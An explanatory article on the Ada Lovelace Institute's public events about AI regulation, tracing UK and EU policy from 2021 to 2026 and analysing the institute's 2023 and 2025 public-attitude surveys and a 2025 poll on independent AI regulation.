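# The Ada Lovelace Institute's public events on AI regulation

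## The institute and its public events

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set it up in 2018. The institute also holds public panels, webinars and report launches, and posts recordings of many of them online. Several of these events deal with AI regulation. Three, held in 2021, 2023 and 2024, were about UK policy, and one in 2023 was about a survey of public attitudes. Others covered AI assistants and accountability for algorithms.

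### Founding, money and directors

The Nuffield Foundation announced the institute in March 2018, with £5 million to spend over five years. Colette Bowe, a trustee of the Foundation, cited two recent cases, the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car and the alleged misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In her view, the public often gets to scrutinise these technologies only after something has gone wrong, and the new institute would start the conversation sooner. The Foundation listed convening "diverse voices" as the institute's first task, ahead of research, so discussion events were part of its work from the beginning.

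Eight organisations joined as partners. Six were learned or scientific bodies: the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust, the Royal Society, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Royal Statistical Society. The other two were techUK, the trade association for technology companies, and an arm of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. The institute's own lists of founding partners now include Luminate, another philanthropic organisation, in place of the Omidyar Network arm.

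In 2018 the partners talked mainly about ethics, meaning agreed frameworks and codes of practice, though Antony Walker, then techUK's deputy chief executive, said that digital ethics complements regulation and cannot replace it. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since focused more on law and now has a research programme on it. According to the institute's *The future of regulation* page, the programme aims to find out how regulation can shift power over data and AI towards the public.

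The Nuffield Foundation still funds the institute. The institute has also received money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation, according to its *Our funders* page, which lists no AI company. The Nuffield Foundation gets its own money from its investments. More recently, it committed £150 million over five years to research on Britain's social problems generally, as Ethical Marketing News' *Nuffield Foundation announces £150 million funding commitment* reported.

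The institute calls itself independent, by which it means independent of government, universities and the private sector. It is much closer to its main funder, the Foundation, which chooses the Director. In a 2026 job advert, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Head of Operations and Strategic Development*, the duties include drafting reports to the Foundation's trustees and managing the institute's integration with the Foundation's personnel and finance departments.

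The institute's mission has stayed much the same throughout. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About* page describes it as ensuring that "data and AI work for people and society". The institute takes this to mean distributing the benefits fairly, and it undertakes to represent people in debates where power is unequal. It therefore holds a position, though a broad one, when it chairs a discussion. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* page gives four objectives for 2025–28. The nearest to regulation is to "evaluate and inform incentives for managing AI risks"; the others concern AI's effects on people, its use in the public sector, and the redistribution of power. The institute's own account of the strategy still includes convening diverse voices among the outcomes by which it judges its work.

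Alan Wilson, the outgoing head of the Alan Turing Institute, became Executive Chair in September 2018 to lead what the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) called an 18-month development phase. The first Director, Carly Kind, started in July 2019. Kind, a human rights lawyer, had been Legal Director of the campaign group Privacy International, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Francine Bennett, a data scientist on the institute's board, became Interim Director in 2023, at first to cover Kind's maternity leave, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023). Kind left in February 2024 to become Australia's Privacy Commissioner. Bennett stayed on while the Nuffield Foundation looked for a successor, as the Foundation explained in *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada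 Lovelace Institute*.

Gaia Marcus became Director in June 2024. Marcus came from the civil service and had once led the Government's National Data Strategy (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). In late 2025, Marcus signed a recruitment letter with Julie Maxton, the chair of the Oversight Board, who had welcomed the institute's creation in 2018 as head of staff at the Royal Society. According to the 2026 job advert, the Director would be going on maternity leave, with two Co-Directors in charge meanwhile. The office is in Farringdon, central London, and staff work from home for part of the week, according to the institute's 2025 advert *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice*.

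### The kinds of event

At a report launch, the Ada Lovelace Institute presents a new report in public and outside speakers discuss it. In its invitation to the launch of *Regulate to innovate*, the institute asks how the UK Government should approach the regulation of AI. It then gives much of its own answer, calling regulation "an indispensable tool" and finding a "significant gap" where the Government's plans should have had a clear approach to it. Outside speakers at a launch are therefore responding to a case the institute has already made, and a listener who takes the event for an open inquiry will misjudge what any agreement or disagreement there means.

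Other events respond to something the Government has done rather than present a new report. The Ada Lovelace Institute held *The UK's industrial approach to AI* in response to a green paper (a government consultation document) on industrial strategy. The institute listed speakers from the AI Now Institute (an American research group), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British trade unions).

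The institute also works with partners, sometimes at other organisations' conferences. At a techUK summit on 3 December 2025, the institute and the Royal Academy of Engineering ran a workshop on designing AI with public participation. Workshops of this sort are meant for the people attending, so a useful video of it is unlikely.

The institute also holds closed, invitation-only roundtables, whose participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. These discussions can shape a report, but outsiders cannot trace an argument to a person, and there is no recording. Anyone who relies only on the public events will miss whatever policymakers or companies were willing to say only in private.

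The Ada Lovelace Institute does not present its events on regulation as a named series. In spring 2025, its *News & events* page listed the four latest events under separate titles. Two were on UK AI policy and two were on health, including "Predicting: The future of health?", about the risks and proper role of AI that predicts illness from people's genes in the UK health system. The regulation events share a subject, but their speakers were not taking part in one continuing debate. If a panel in 2024 did not discuss a question from 2021, that does not show that anyone had settled it.

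As of early December, no 2026 event on AI regulation organised by the institute itself has come to light, though two events come close. The first was an 8 June session called *Securing the Future of AI* at London Tech Week, a commercial technology conference, which had Marcus on the programme with Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The conference's description of the session mentioned governance and whether guardrails help innovation. The second was a one-day symposium announced for 5 November at the institute's premises. According to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Public Sector 2026* listing, its subject was how public bodies involve citizens and civil society organisations when they adopt AI. That concerns how government uses AI, and only indirectly what the law should require of the people who build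 it.

### Finding a recording and the report behind it

The simplest place to start is the event's page on the institute's website. The institute normally lists the title, the speakers and their employers, the chair if there was one, and a few paragraphs of background with the questions for discussion. If a video exists, it is often on the same page, and pages for launches link to the report. If the video is missing, the next place to look is the institute's YouTube channel, where the institute directs visitors for past events. Searching there for the exact title works better than searching for the subject, since the events have no series name.

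The event pages do not usually include a transcript or any account of the discussion. The institute wrote the text beforehand as an invitation and mostly left it unchanged. The page for the debate on industrial policy still contains an invitation to "join", although the event is long over. The pages are good evidence of what the institute wanted to ask and who agreed to come, but not of what the speakers said. A speaker from a trade union federation may well have talked about workers' rights, but only a recording or a write-up can establish that.

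Going from a subject to its events is harder. The institute keeps a page for each research programme that lists projects, reports, blog posts and events, but the most relevant page, on the future of regulation, is incomplete. It lists *Regulating AI in the UK*, the report behind the 2023 event of the same name, but not the event itself. The only event listed is a discussion of the Government's plans to reform the GDPR, the European privacy law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Someone relying on this page alone would conclude that the institute had held no public events on AI regulation, so it is safer to start with the event and look for the report.

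The 2023 event and its report share a main title but have different subtitles, and a search for either will bring up both. The report is the better source for the institute's argument because it sets out the evidence and recommendations in full. The recording includes outsiders' responses to them.

### Terms and background

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind current chatbots. EU law uses a related term, "general-purpose AI model". These models are difficult for regulators because responsibility is spread along a chain. One company trains the model, a second builds a recruitment tool on top of it, and an employer buys the tool. If the tool unfairly rejects older applicants, they deal with the employer, though the fault may lie in a model that the employer has never been able to inspect.

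Accountability, in the sense relevant to these events, is a relationship in which those who build or use a system must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A company that publishes a long description of its model is transparent, but it is not yet accountable if nobody has the power to act on that description.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

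Britain and the European Union take different legal approaches to regulating AI. In a white paper of March 2023, the UK Government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying a set of shared principles in its own sector. These regulators already understand their sectors, such as medicine or banking, but some problems fall outside any one regulator's remit. This can easily happen with foundation models, because they are used across all sectors. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still described the British legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators handling some of the harms and no single body to co-ordinate them.

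The EU passed one law for AI as a whole, the AI Act. Its duties grow with the risk of the use, so software for sorting job applications carries heavier obligations than a spam filter. It also has additional duties for general-purpose models. A single statute closes some of the gaps between regulators, but it still needs people to enforce it. The Ada Lovelace Institute has been cautious about Europe's record on enforcement, remarking of the GDPR that without well-resourced enforcement bodies the law's full potential was yet to be determined.

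Britain has made little progress towards a single AI law. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). He argued partly that existing law already covers a great deal, so much that copyright rules make it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. The Government's reply to the parliamentary committee was due by 14 November, but campaigners and experts were still waiting for it on 1 December, when they wrote to the Prime Minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

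## UK and EU rules: three events from 2021 to 2024

When the Ada Lovelace Institute held the first of these events, the UK Government had promised a policy on regulating AI but had not yet written it. By the second, in July 2023, it had published the policy and finished consulting on it. By the third, in 2024, a new Government was talking mostly about investment. Over the same period, the EU drafted, argued over and passed its AI Act.

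### The launch of *Regulate to innovate*, 2021

The Government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 aimed to make Britain an "AI superpower" but left open how the law should treat AI. The Office for AI, the government unit in charge, promised a white paper on the question for early 2022. On 29 November 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute published Harry Farmer's *Regulate to innovate*, which made recommendations for that white paper.

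The undated event page describes the report as new, so the launch probably took place within weeks of the report's publication. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists Andrew Strait, one of its associate directors, as chair. The speakers were Reuben Binns, who works on human-centred computing at Oxford, and Sana Khareghani, then head of the Office for AI. Khareghani's office had to write the white paper, so the institute was putting its case to the official best placed to act on it. The advertised questions were about the Government's options, what robust regulation would mean for the UK's AI industry, and how regulators could cope with a technology that is complex, opaque and usable for almost anything. A recording is on the event page.

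Farmer argued in the report that clear rules help innovation, for three reasons. A company that knows what the law requires can experiment without worrying about what it might later be blamed for. People are more willing to use a technology if they trust the rules around it. British companies also need to sell abroad, where other governments were already drafting their own rules. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and a British product that failed to meet foreign standards could lose those markets whatever British law required. Farmer compared regulation to the brakes on a car, which let the driver go somewhere new safely.

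The point about exports is probably the strongest, since it holds even for someone who sees only drawbacks in regulation. The evidence on growth is weaker. Farmer cites the life sciences and financial technology, two British industries that have done well under demanding regulators. These cases show that strict rules and growth can go together, but the rules may not have caused the growth. Farmer also chose not to examine the Government's belief that wider use of AI would make the economy grow.

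The main recommendation was two layers of rules. A central body would oversee statutory rules for AI that applied in every field, and each regulator would then write a code of practice for its own sector. Farmer argued that AI raises some of the same problems everywhere, such as who is responsible for an automated decision, but that a recruitment tool and a medical scanner go wrong in different ways. No existing framework, whether for finance, medicine or product safety, could cover all of it. The institute also wanted more money for regulators, formal arrangements for them to share expertise, and a review of whether they needed new powers. It asked the Government to protect the journalists, academics and whistleblowers who investigate AI systems from outside, because regulators would not see every harm.

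### Proposals for the EU AI Act, 2022

The EU already had a draft law, so the institute could propose changes to its text. In 2022 it published 18 recommendations, which built on a legal opinion it had commissioned from Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law. EU Reporter published the institute's press release under the headline *'Globally significant' AI Act must recognise those affected by AI*.

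The institute's basic objection was that the Commission had treated AI as a product, to be checked before sale. Product law deals mainly with manufacturers and buyers. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is neither, and may not know the tool exists. The institute therefore wanted the Act to recognise "affected persons" and give them legal rights to complain and take collective action. It also wanted civil society organisations to help set the technical standards companies would follow, because the standards bodies had little experience of social questions.

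Other proposals dealt with risk. The draft judged a system by its "intended purpose", which the seller largely declares. The institute preferred to judge it by its "reasonably foreseeable" purpose. Under that test, if a company sold face-analysis software for market research but knew that employers were likely to use it on job applicants, it could not avoid the heavier duties by leaving recruitment out of the stated purpose. The institute also wanted regular evaluations of high-risk systems after deployment, and a ban on emotion recognition and on sorting people by biometric data, with exceptions only where strong evidence justified them.

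The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 includes some of these proposals. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Whether a system is high-risk still depends mostly on its intended purpose. The right to complain is also fairly modest, because the authority must take a complaint into account but the complainant is not guaranteed a remedy. Many other organisations lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much the institute's proposals mattered.

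The institute held workshops on the EU's plans in 2021, while preparing *Regulate to innovate*, but these were research meetings, not public events. Connor Dunlop, of the institute's staff, gave a recorded talk on the AI Act, but at *AI Summer session 3*, an event organised by NetGain Partnership, a group of philanthropic foundations.

### The white paper and a closed roundtable, 2023

The Government published its white paper on 29 March 2023, more than a year late. It set out five principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. Organisations should be suitably open about their use of AI and able to explain what it does. They should treat people fairly, and someone should be clearly answerable for each system. The last principle, contestability and redress, is that people should be able to challenge a decision and have harm put right.

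The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, would decide what fairness required of a bank's lending software. At first, regulators would have no legal obligation to consider the principles, though the Government said it might later create a duty to "have regard" to them. A central team in government would monitor risks, look out for new developments and help regulators co-ordinate, but it would not be a new AI regulator.

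The Government called this approach "adaptable", as reported in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, and said it would encourage responsible innovation while keeping public trust. The case for it is reasonable. The same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and sector regulators are well placed to tell the difference. A regulator can also revise its guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, because its lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models when the draft Act was already well advanced.

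In May, while the consultation was still open, the institute held a closed roundtable on how to respond to it. One participant was Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected By Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data. Cantwell-Corn described the discussion in *Ada Lovelace Institute roundtable on the AI White Paper* without naming the speakers, and made clear that the account was personal.

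The group concentrated on redress and on the central team. Some participants complained that the white paper ignored how badly existing routes to redress were working. The courts had backlogs, ombudsman schemes had limits, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was overstretched. The Government was giving regulators more to do without offering new powers or saying where the money would come from. Participants also saw a contradiction between the white paper, which promised that people could contest automated decisions, and a data protection bill then before Parliament, which would weaken people's rights over those decisions.

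They were less sure what to do about it. A separate system of redress for AI might cut these harms off from established forms of accountability. The group discussed at length what an AI ombudsman could and could not do. Some wanted groups to be able to complain on behalf of many people, as consumer bodies already can through "super-complaints". One participant raised the works councils of Germany and Austria, which give employees' representatives a legal say over new technology. Participants wanted charities and unions to have real influence, but did not want the state to leave the job of finding and fixing harms to them.

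Much of this reappears in the institute's July report. In it, the institute cites a recent workshop for the point about courts and tribunals, recommends piloting an AI ombudsman, criticises the data bill and asks for public money to help civil society groups take part. It does not recommend works councils. The institute may already have had some of these ideas, since it chose the topics for discussion. It thanks more than thirty organisations, including DeepMind, the ICO, the Office for AI and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), for attending its two roundtables, but does not say who attended which.

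### *Regulating AI in the UK*, July 2023

The second public event took place on 18 July 2023. The institute held it with AWO, a law firm that had analysed the white paper for it, according to Connected By Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). Neither the Digest nor the institute's events listing names the speakers, but the listing gives the event's subtitle, "Recommendations to strengthen the Government's proposed framework". The event was based on the institute's report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by Matt Davies with Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve.

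The authors credit the Government with adopting several ideas from *Regulate to innovate*, including the central functions and "domain-neutral statutory rules". The second credit is too generous, because the principles applied across all sectors but were not statutory, as the authors explain a few pages later.

They then set three tests for the Government's plan: whether the principles would apply across the whole economy (coverage), whether regulators and others would have the powers and money to make them work (capability), and whether all this would happen before risky systems became entrenched (urgency).

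AWO's analysis is the best evidence on coverage. The lawyers took three imaginary cases and assessed what protection people would have if the Government's plans and the data bill both went through. In one, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. Data protection and equality law would impose some requirements, but would not deal with every harm or stop the employer from using the tool. A regulator would be unlikely to step in, because responsibility would fall to the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, both short of information, powers and money. A worker might have trouble finding out what the tool had done, though the rules on pay statements could help a little.

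A worker who does find out might have a claim if the tool had discriminated against them or misused their data, but not if it had only made their working conditions worse. They would have to bring a civil claim for the data breach and go to an employment tribunal for the discrimination, and their access to the tribunal might depend on their employment status. AWO judged it impractical for individuals to enforce these rights.

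In another of AWO's cases, a lender analyses biometric data from mortgage applicants. An applicant would find the harm even harder to detect, but would be much better placed to get redress. The FCA has strong powers and oversees only one sector, and the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints free of charge. The protection people get from the same principles therefore depends heavily on the sector. Recruitment, policing, benefits and much of retail have no single regulator with clear overall responsibility. AWO's cases are legal opinions about hypothetical facts, so they do not show how often such harms happen, but they count against the Government's claim that existing regulators could apply the principles across the economy.

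The first five of the 18 recommendations follow from these gaps. The institute asked the Government to rethink the data bill, review people's legal rights, publish a plain statement of those rights, consider creating the ombudsman, and say who would apply the principles where no regulator was in charge. The ombudsman would give people a single place to take complaints and tell regulators what was going wrong.

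The next seven recommendations were about capability. The institute wanted a legal duty on regulators to consider the principles. It also wanted reports to Parliament, because a regulator could otherwise satisfy a duty to "have regard" to the principles just by saying that it had done so. It wanted regulators to have a common set of powers, including power over developers before a product goes on sale, and clearer law on who is liable when AI causes harm. It compared AI with civil aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where regulators' annual budgets run to tens of millions of pounds or more. In February 2024 the Government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. The institute's other recommendations in this group were formal channels and funding for civil society groups, and support for standards and independent checks, though it warned ministers not to rely too much on a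 young auditing industry.

### Advice to the Foundation Model Taskforce

The last six recommendations concerned foundation models. The Government had given £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead research on AI safety. The institute welcomed the money but thought "safety" should cover everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, as well as catastrophic ones. It argued that both kinds of harm would need many of the same solutions, above all regulators able to examine the companies that build the models.

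The Ada Lovelace Institute's shorter briefing, published on the day of the event, recommended setting aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models and reviewing how far regulators could enforce existing data protection and copyright law against these models. The institute also wanted the Government, which was relying heavily on industry for information about AI, to learn more for itself.

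The full report suggests several quick pilot projects for the Taskforce. One is a national record of AI failures and near misses. In a survey cited in the report, 96% of 51 experts agreed that AI laboratories should report such incidents to the state. Another is a set of tests at two levels. Testers would examine the underlying model for problems such as false statements or instructions for making a bomb, and then the finished application in its setting, such as medical diagnosis. Both levels are needed because a model that passes general tests can still perform badly in a hospital.

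A further pilot would track the use of computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, which is easier to monitor than data or talent, so the Government could get early warning of more capable systems. Developers would also tell the Government when they began a large training run. The institute proposed starting with voluntary agreements or contracts, then making reporting compulsory. Developers of any powerful model available in Britain would have to report on their training data, internal audits and supply chains. The institute did not want to limit this duty to "frontier" models, a term it considered hard to define and likely to shift.

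The Taskforce is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Government did not introduce compulsory reporting. In a later statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute urged ministers to introduce binding legislation as soon as possible, rather than wait for companies to stop co-operating or for a scandal like the Post Office's. The Government had given the speed of AI development as a reason to avoid legislation, but the institute saw it as a reason to start early. It pointed out that a law would probably take a year or more to pass, and that ChatGPT and similar systems had gone from a research niche to mass use in about that time.

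### The industrial policy panel, 2024

The third event, *The UK's industrial approach to AI – what's next?*, took place after the change of government in July 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives no date, but its invitation refers to the Budget that Rachel Reeves had "just delivered", which was on 30 October. The speakers were Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Mary Towers of the TUC. The institute asked them whether Labour's announcements formed a coherent industrial approach, and what was new about it.

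Industrial policy means using public money, purchasing and other support to influence what companies build. Regulation cannot make anyone develop a useful product, although it can forbid a harmful one. The Government's plans at the time included a National Data Library, a review of barriers to AI adoption, and an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Government was also due to consult on regulation, but most of its plans were about growth.

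The institute had been moving towards this subject since at least 2023, when the last of its 18 recommendations was for public investment in AI. It was concerned that a few large companies were setting the direction of the technology, and noted that 21% of new AI PhDs had gone to work in industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. It thought building a rival to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would be poor value for the state. It preferred support for things the market was neglecting, such as recommendation systems for public services or data tools for local councils.

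By 2024 the institute was also working on public compute, meaning computing power that the state pays for and makes available, for example to researchers and small firms, most of whom otherwise have to rent it from large technology companies. If the state owns the machines, it can choose which projects use them, but without conditions it may just be subsidising work that companies would have done anyway, on chips from the same dominant suppliers. The institute had in mind a "market-shaping approach", in which public spending changes what the industry produces.

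A recording of the panel is available. Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI* reports on a different event that Towers and Strait both attended. Towers wanted "context-specific" legislation, but said that consultation and collective bargaining were also forms of regulation. This is similar to the idea of works councils, which someone raised at the 2023 roundtable, and it suggests a way to regulate AI at work that relies less on overstretched regulators.

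The Action Plan came out in January 2025 without the consultation on regulation. It included a promise to expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030.

### The law in late 2026

Britain still has no general AI law, and the minister responsible has shown little enthusiasm for one. The data bill that the institute opposed in 2023 fell at the 2024 election, but Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made a similar change to automated decisions, against the institute's recommendation. Organisations can now make most decisions with serious effects on people by computer alone, which the law previously allowed only in a few cases. They must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

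Pressure for legislation continues. Birtwistle, who contributed to the 2023 report, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on AI and human rights, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In a foreword to the Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), the MP Victoria Collins pointed out that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked the G7 governments to act, and took this as a sign that it was time to do so. Their request weakens the argument that the industry doesn't want regulation, although companies that ask for regulation may want a particular kind.

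The EU has delayed part of its AI Act. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under the amended Act, they start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The December 2027 date applies to hiring software. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU can complain to an authority, but the Act's main duties on the software's developer will not apply.

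## What the public wants: the 2023 survey event

One of Farmer's arguments for regulation in 2021 was that people are more willing to use a technology if they trust the rules around it. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since run two large surveys and a smaller poll on what people in Britain think of AI and how they want the state to control it. It ran the first survey with the Alan Turing Institute, and the two institutes discussed the results at an online event on 6 June 2023, six weeks before the event on the white paper.

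The event lasted an hour. According to the agenda in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), Florence Enock of the Turing Institute and Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute had ten minutes to present the findings. Four panellists then gave short responses and answered questions for half an hour. Andrew Strait chaired the event, as he had the 2021 launch.

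The panellists were Helen Margetts of the Turing Institute and Oxford, Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, Shannon Vallor of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, and Ben Lyons of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body. According to the Minderoo Centre, Vallor also had a post at the Turing Institute, so only Neff and Lyons came from outside the two organisations behind the survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute posted a recording on its event page.

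### How the survey worked

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales. The research company Kantar ran the survey in November and December 2022, using a standing panel of almost 25,000 people it had recruited by random sampling. Most respondents answered online, but Kantar interviewed by telephone the 252 who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population. They did not report differences between ethnic groups because only 90 respondents were Black.

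In a government survey earlier in 2022, only 13% of people thought they could fully explain what AI is. The researchers therefore gave a short definition of AI and described each of 17 specific uses before asking about it. The uses included unlocking a phone with facial recognition, targeted advertising, assessing claims for welfare benefits, driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, each person answered questions on only nine uses. Most figures for a single use therefore come from about 2,000 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

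Respondents rated how beneficial they thought each use would be, from "very" to "not at all", and separately how concerned they were about it. Someone could therefore call a use both very beneficial and very concerning, which they could not have done if asked only whether they were for or against AI. The researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating to get a net score, then averaged the scores for each use.

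The averages leave out some of what the separate questions measured. The average for AI that assesses welfare claims was very close to zero, and the researchers described this use as divisive. But such an average could mean that the public was split into two camps, that most people had mixed feelings, or that most did not feel strongly either way.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the interviews began, and the 17 uses did not include general-purpose chatbots. The survey discussed at the June event therefore recorded opinions from before most people had tried one.

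### Cancer scans and job applications

A majority saw 11 of the 17 uses as beneficial, and a majority were concerned about six. By net score, benefits outweighed concerns for ten uses and concerns outweighed benefits for five.

The most popular use was estimating a patient's risk of cancer from a scan, which 88% thought beneficial, though only 34% had heard of it before. Asked to pick specific advantages, 82% chose earlier detection and 53% chose less human error. But 56% worried that doctors would rely too much on the technology rather than their own judgement, and 47% worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake.

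Driverless cars caused the most concern, at 72%, but the answers on recruitment are more useful for thinking about regulation. More than half of respondents were concerned about AI that assesses job applicants, and 64% feared that employers would rely on it too much. But 49% saw speed as an advantage, and 41% thought the software was less likely than a person to discriminate. Only 13% thought it would be more accurate than human recruiters. These views are fairly consistent, since a tool can be fast and impartial but still bad at choosing people.

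The survey ended with general questions about control. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations and 59% chose a clear procedure for appealing to a human. Only 41% said an independent regulator should make sure that AI is used safely, though this was the most common answer. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 43% thought the companies developing AI should be responsible for this, compared with 17% of people over 55.

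### The second survey

The two institutes repeated the survey in October and November 2024 and published the results in March 2025. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) questioned 3,513 people, again from a randomly recruited panel. This time everyone was asked about all eight uses of AI. Six came from the first survey, and the two new ones were mental health chatbots and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. NatCen included extra people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, and the researchers then weighted the results to match the national population.

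In this survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. According to NatCen, people across the political spectrum felt this way.

The question seems to have been the same in both surveys, judging by how Imogen Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes it. But the first survey covered Great Britain and the second the whole UK. The second also used a different definition of AI, which now mentioned generating text and images, and its respondents had just been thinking about a different set of uses. The Institute therefore treats the comparison as a sign of a trend rather than proof of one.

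That seems about right, though the rise is probably real. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two or three points. Adding Northern Ireland cannot explain the rise either, because only 4% of respondents lived there. The different definition and uses could account for some of the ten points, but probably not all of them.

People saw about as much benefit in most uses of AI as before, but were more worried. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59%, although no more people had heard of this use than in 2022 (18%, compared with 19%). The rise may therefore reflect general unease about AI more than anything people had learned about its use in welfare.

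The institute also reports that benefits outweigh concerns for three of the six uses covered by both surveys, down from five. This overstates the change a little, because the five include welfare assessments, which the first report described as evenly balanced.

The larger samples of some minorities showed that concern about facial recognition in policing varied by ethnicity. Overall, 91% of respondents thought it beneficial and 39% were concerned about it, but the share concerned was 57% among Black respondents and 52% among Asian respondents. A minister who looked only at the national figures would conclude that the police could go ahead, and would overlook the people most afraid of being falsely accused.

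### The December 2025 poll

The institute's third exercise dealt only with regulation. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the institute surveyed 1,928 UK adults in late 2025 and that the results came out in early December, a day after the technology minister had "effectively dismissed" a general AI bill.

The survey's headline figure was 89%, but accounts differ on what those respondents supported. *Public support independent AI regulation*, a report in the trade publication CIR Magazine, describes the figure as support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and the institute's press release used similar words. In *Great (public) expectations*, the institute's Parker (2025) describes a softer question, to which 89% answered that it was important that AI "is regulated independently" and 1% that it was "not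 at all" important.

These claims are different, because someone could think independent regulation important and be content for the Financial Conduct Authority or the Information Commissioner's Office to do it, with no new body. In other questions about enforcement, 89% wanted the Government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI tools that cause harm, 85% wanted them to be able to remove harmful tools from public access, and 82% wanted compulsory safety testing. The poll is therefore good evidence that people want someone independent of the companies to have real powers, but weaker evidence that they want a single new AI regulator.

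According to Parker, 84% of respondents were also concerned that the Government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. This helps explain why independence was so popular. The Government would have to set up any such system, and a regulator that people saw as close to it might not reassure the public much.

### From opinion to policy

The institute argues from these figures that government policy does not match what the public wants, and that this will hold back the use of AI. In *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the institute, wrote that there would be "no greater barrier" to achieving AI's potential than a lack of public trust. There are several reasons to be careful about basing policy on the polls.

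Most respondents had never come across AI that reads cancer scans or assesses benefit claims, and gave their opinions after reading a short description. Those opinions may change as people learn more.

But knowing more does not reliably make people keener on AI or less worried about it. In the 2022 survey, people who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to think that the benefits of facial recognition outweighed the concerns. *What does the public think about AI?*, a research review by the AI policy institute GovAI, reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried. Ministers therefore can't count on demand for regulation fading as people learn about the technology.

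Question wording is a bigger problem, at least for the headline numbers. The share favouring an independent regulator was 33% in a government survey in 2019, 41% in the institute's 2022 survey and 89% in its 2025 poll. These figures don't establish a surge in support, because the questions differed. In the first two surveys, respondents were asked who should be in charge, and an independent regulator competed with other answers. In 2025, respondents rated the importance of independent regulation by itself, and they had little reason to call it unimportant.

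The public can look quite different when other organisations ask the questions. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, reports a survey of over 2,000 UK adults. They were more likely than not to think that AI would make things better for themselves, the economy and society, though 66% also thought it likely to increase unemployment. Curiosity was their most common feeling about AI, whereas Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* notes that nervousness was the most common in a different survey from 2023. For its *2025 Poll Results* (2025), the campaign group ControlAI asked about turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator, and 74% were in favour. Each organisation got an answer that suited its case, which doesn't make any of them dishonest, but a single percentage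 from any of them deserves some suspicion.

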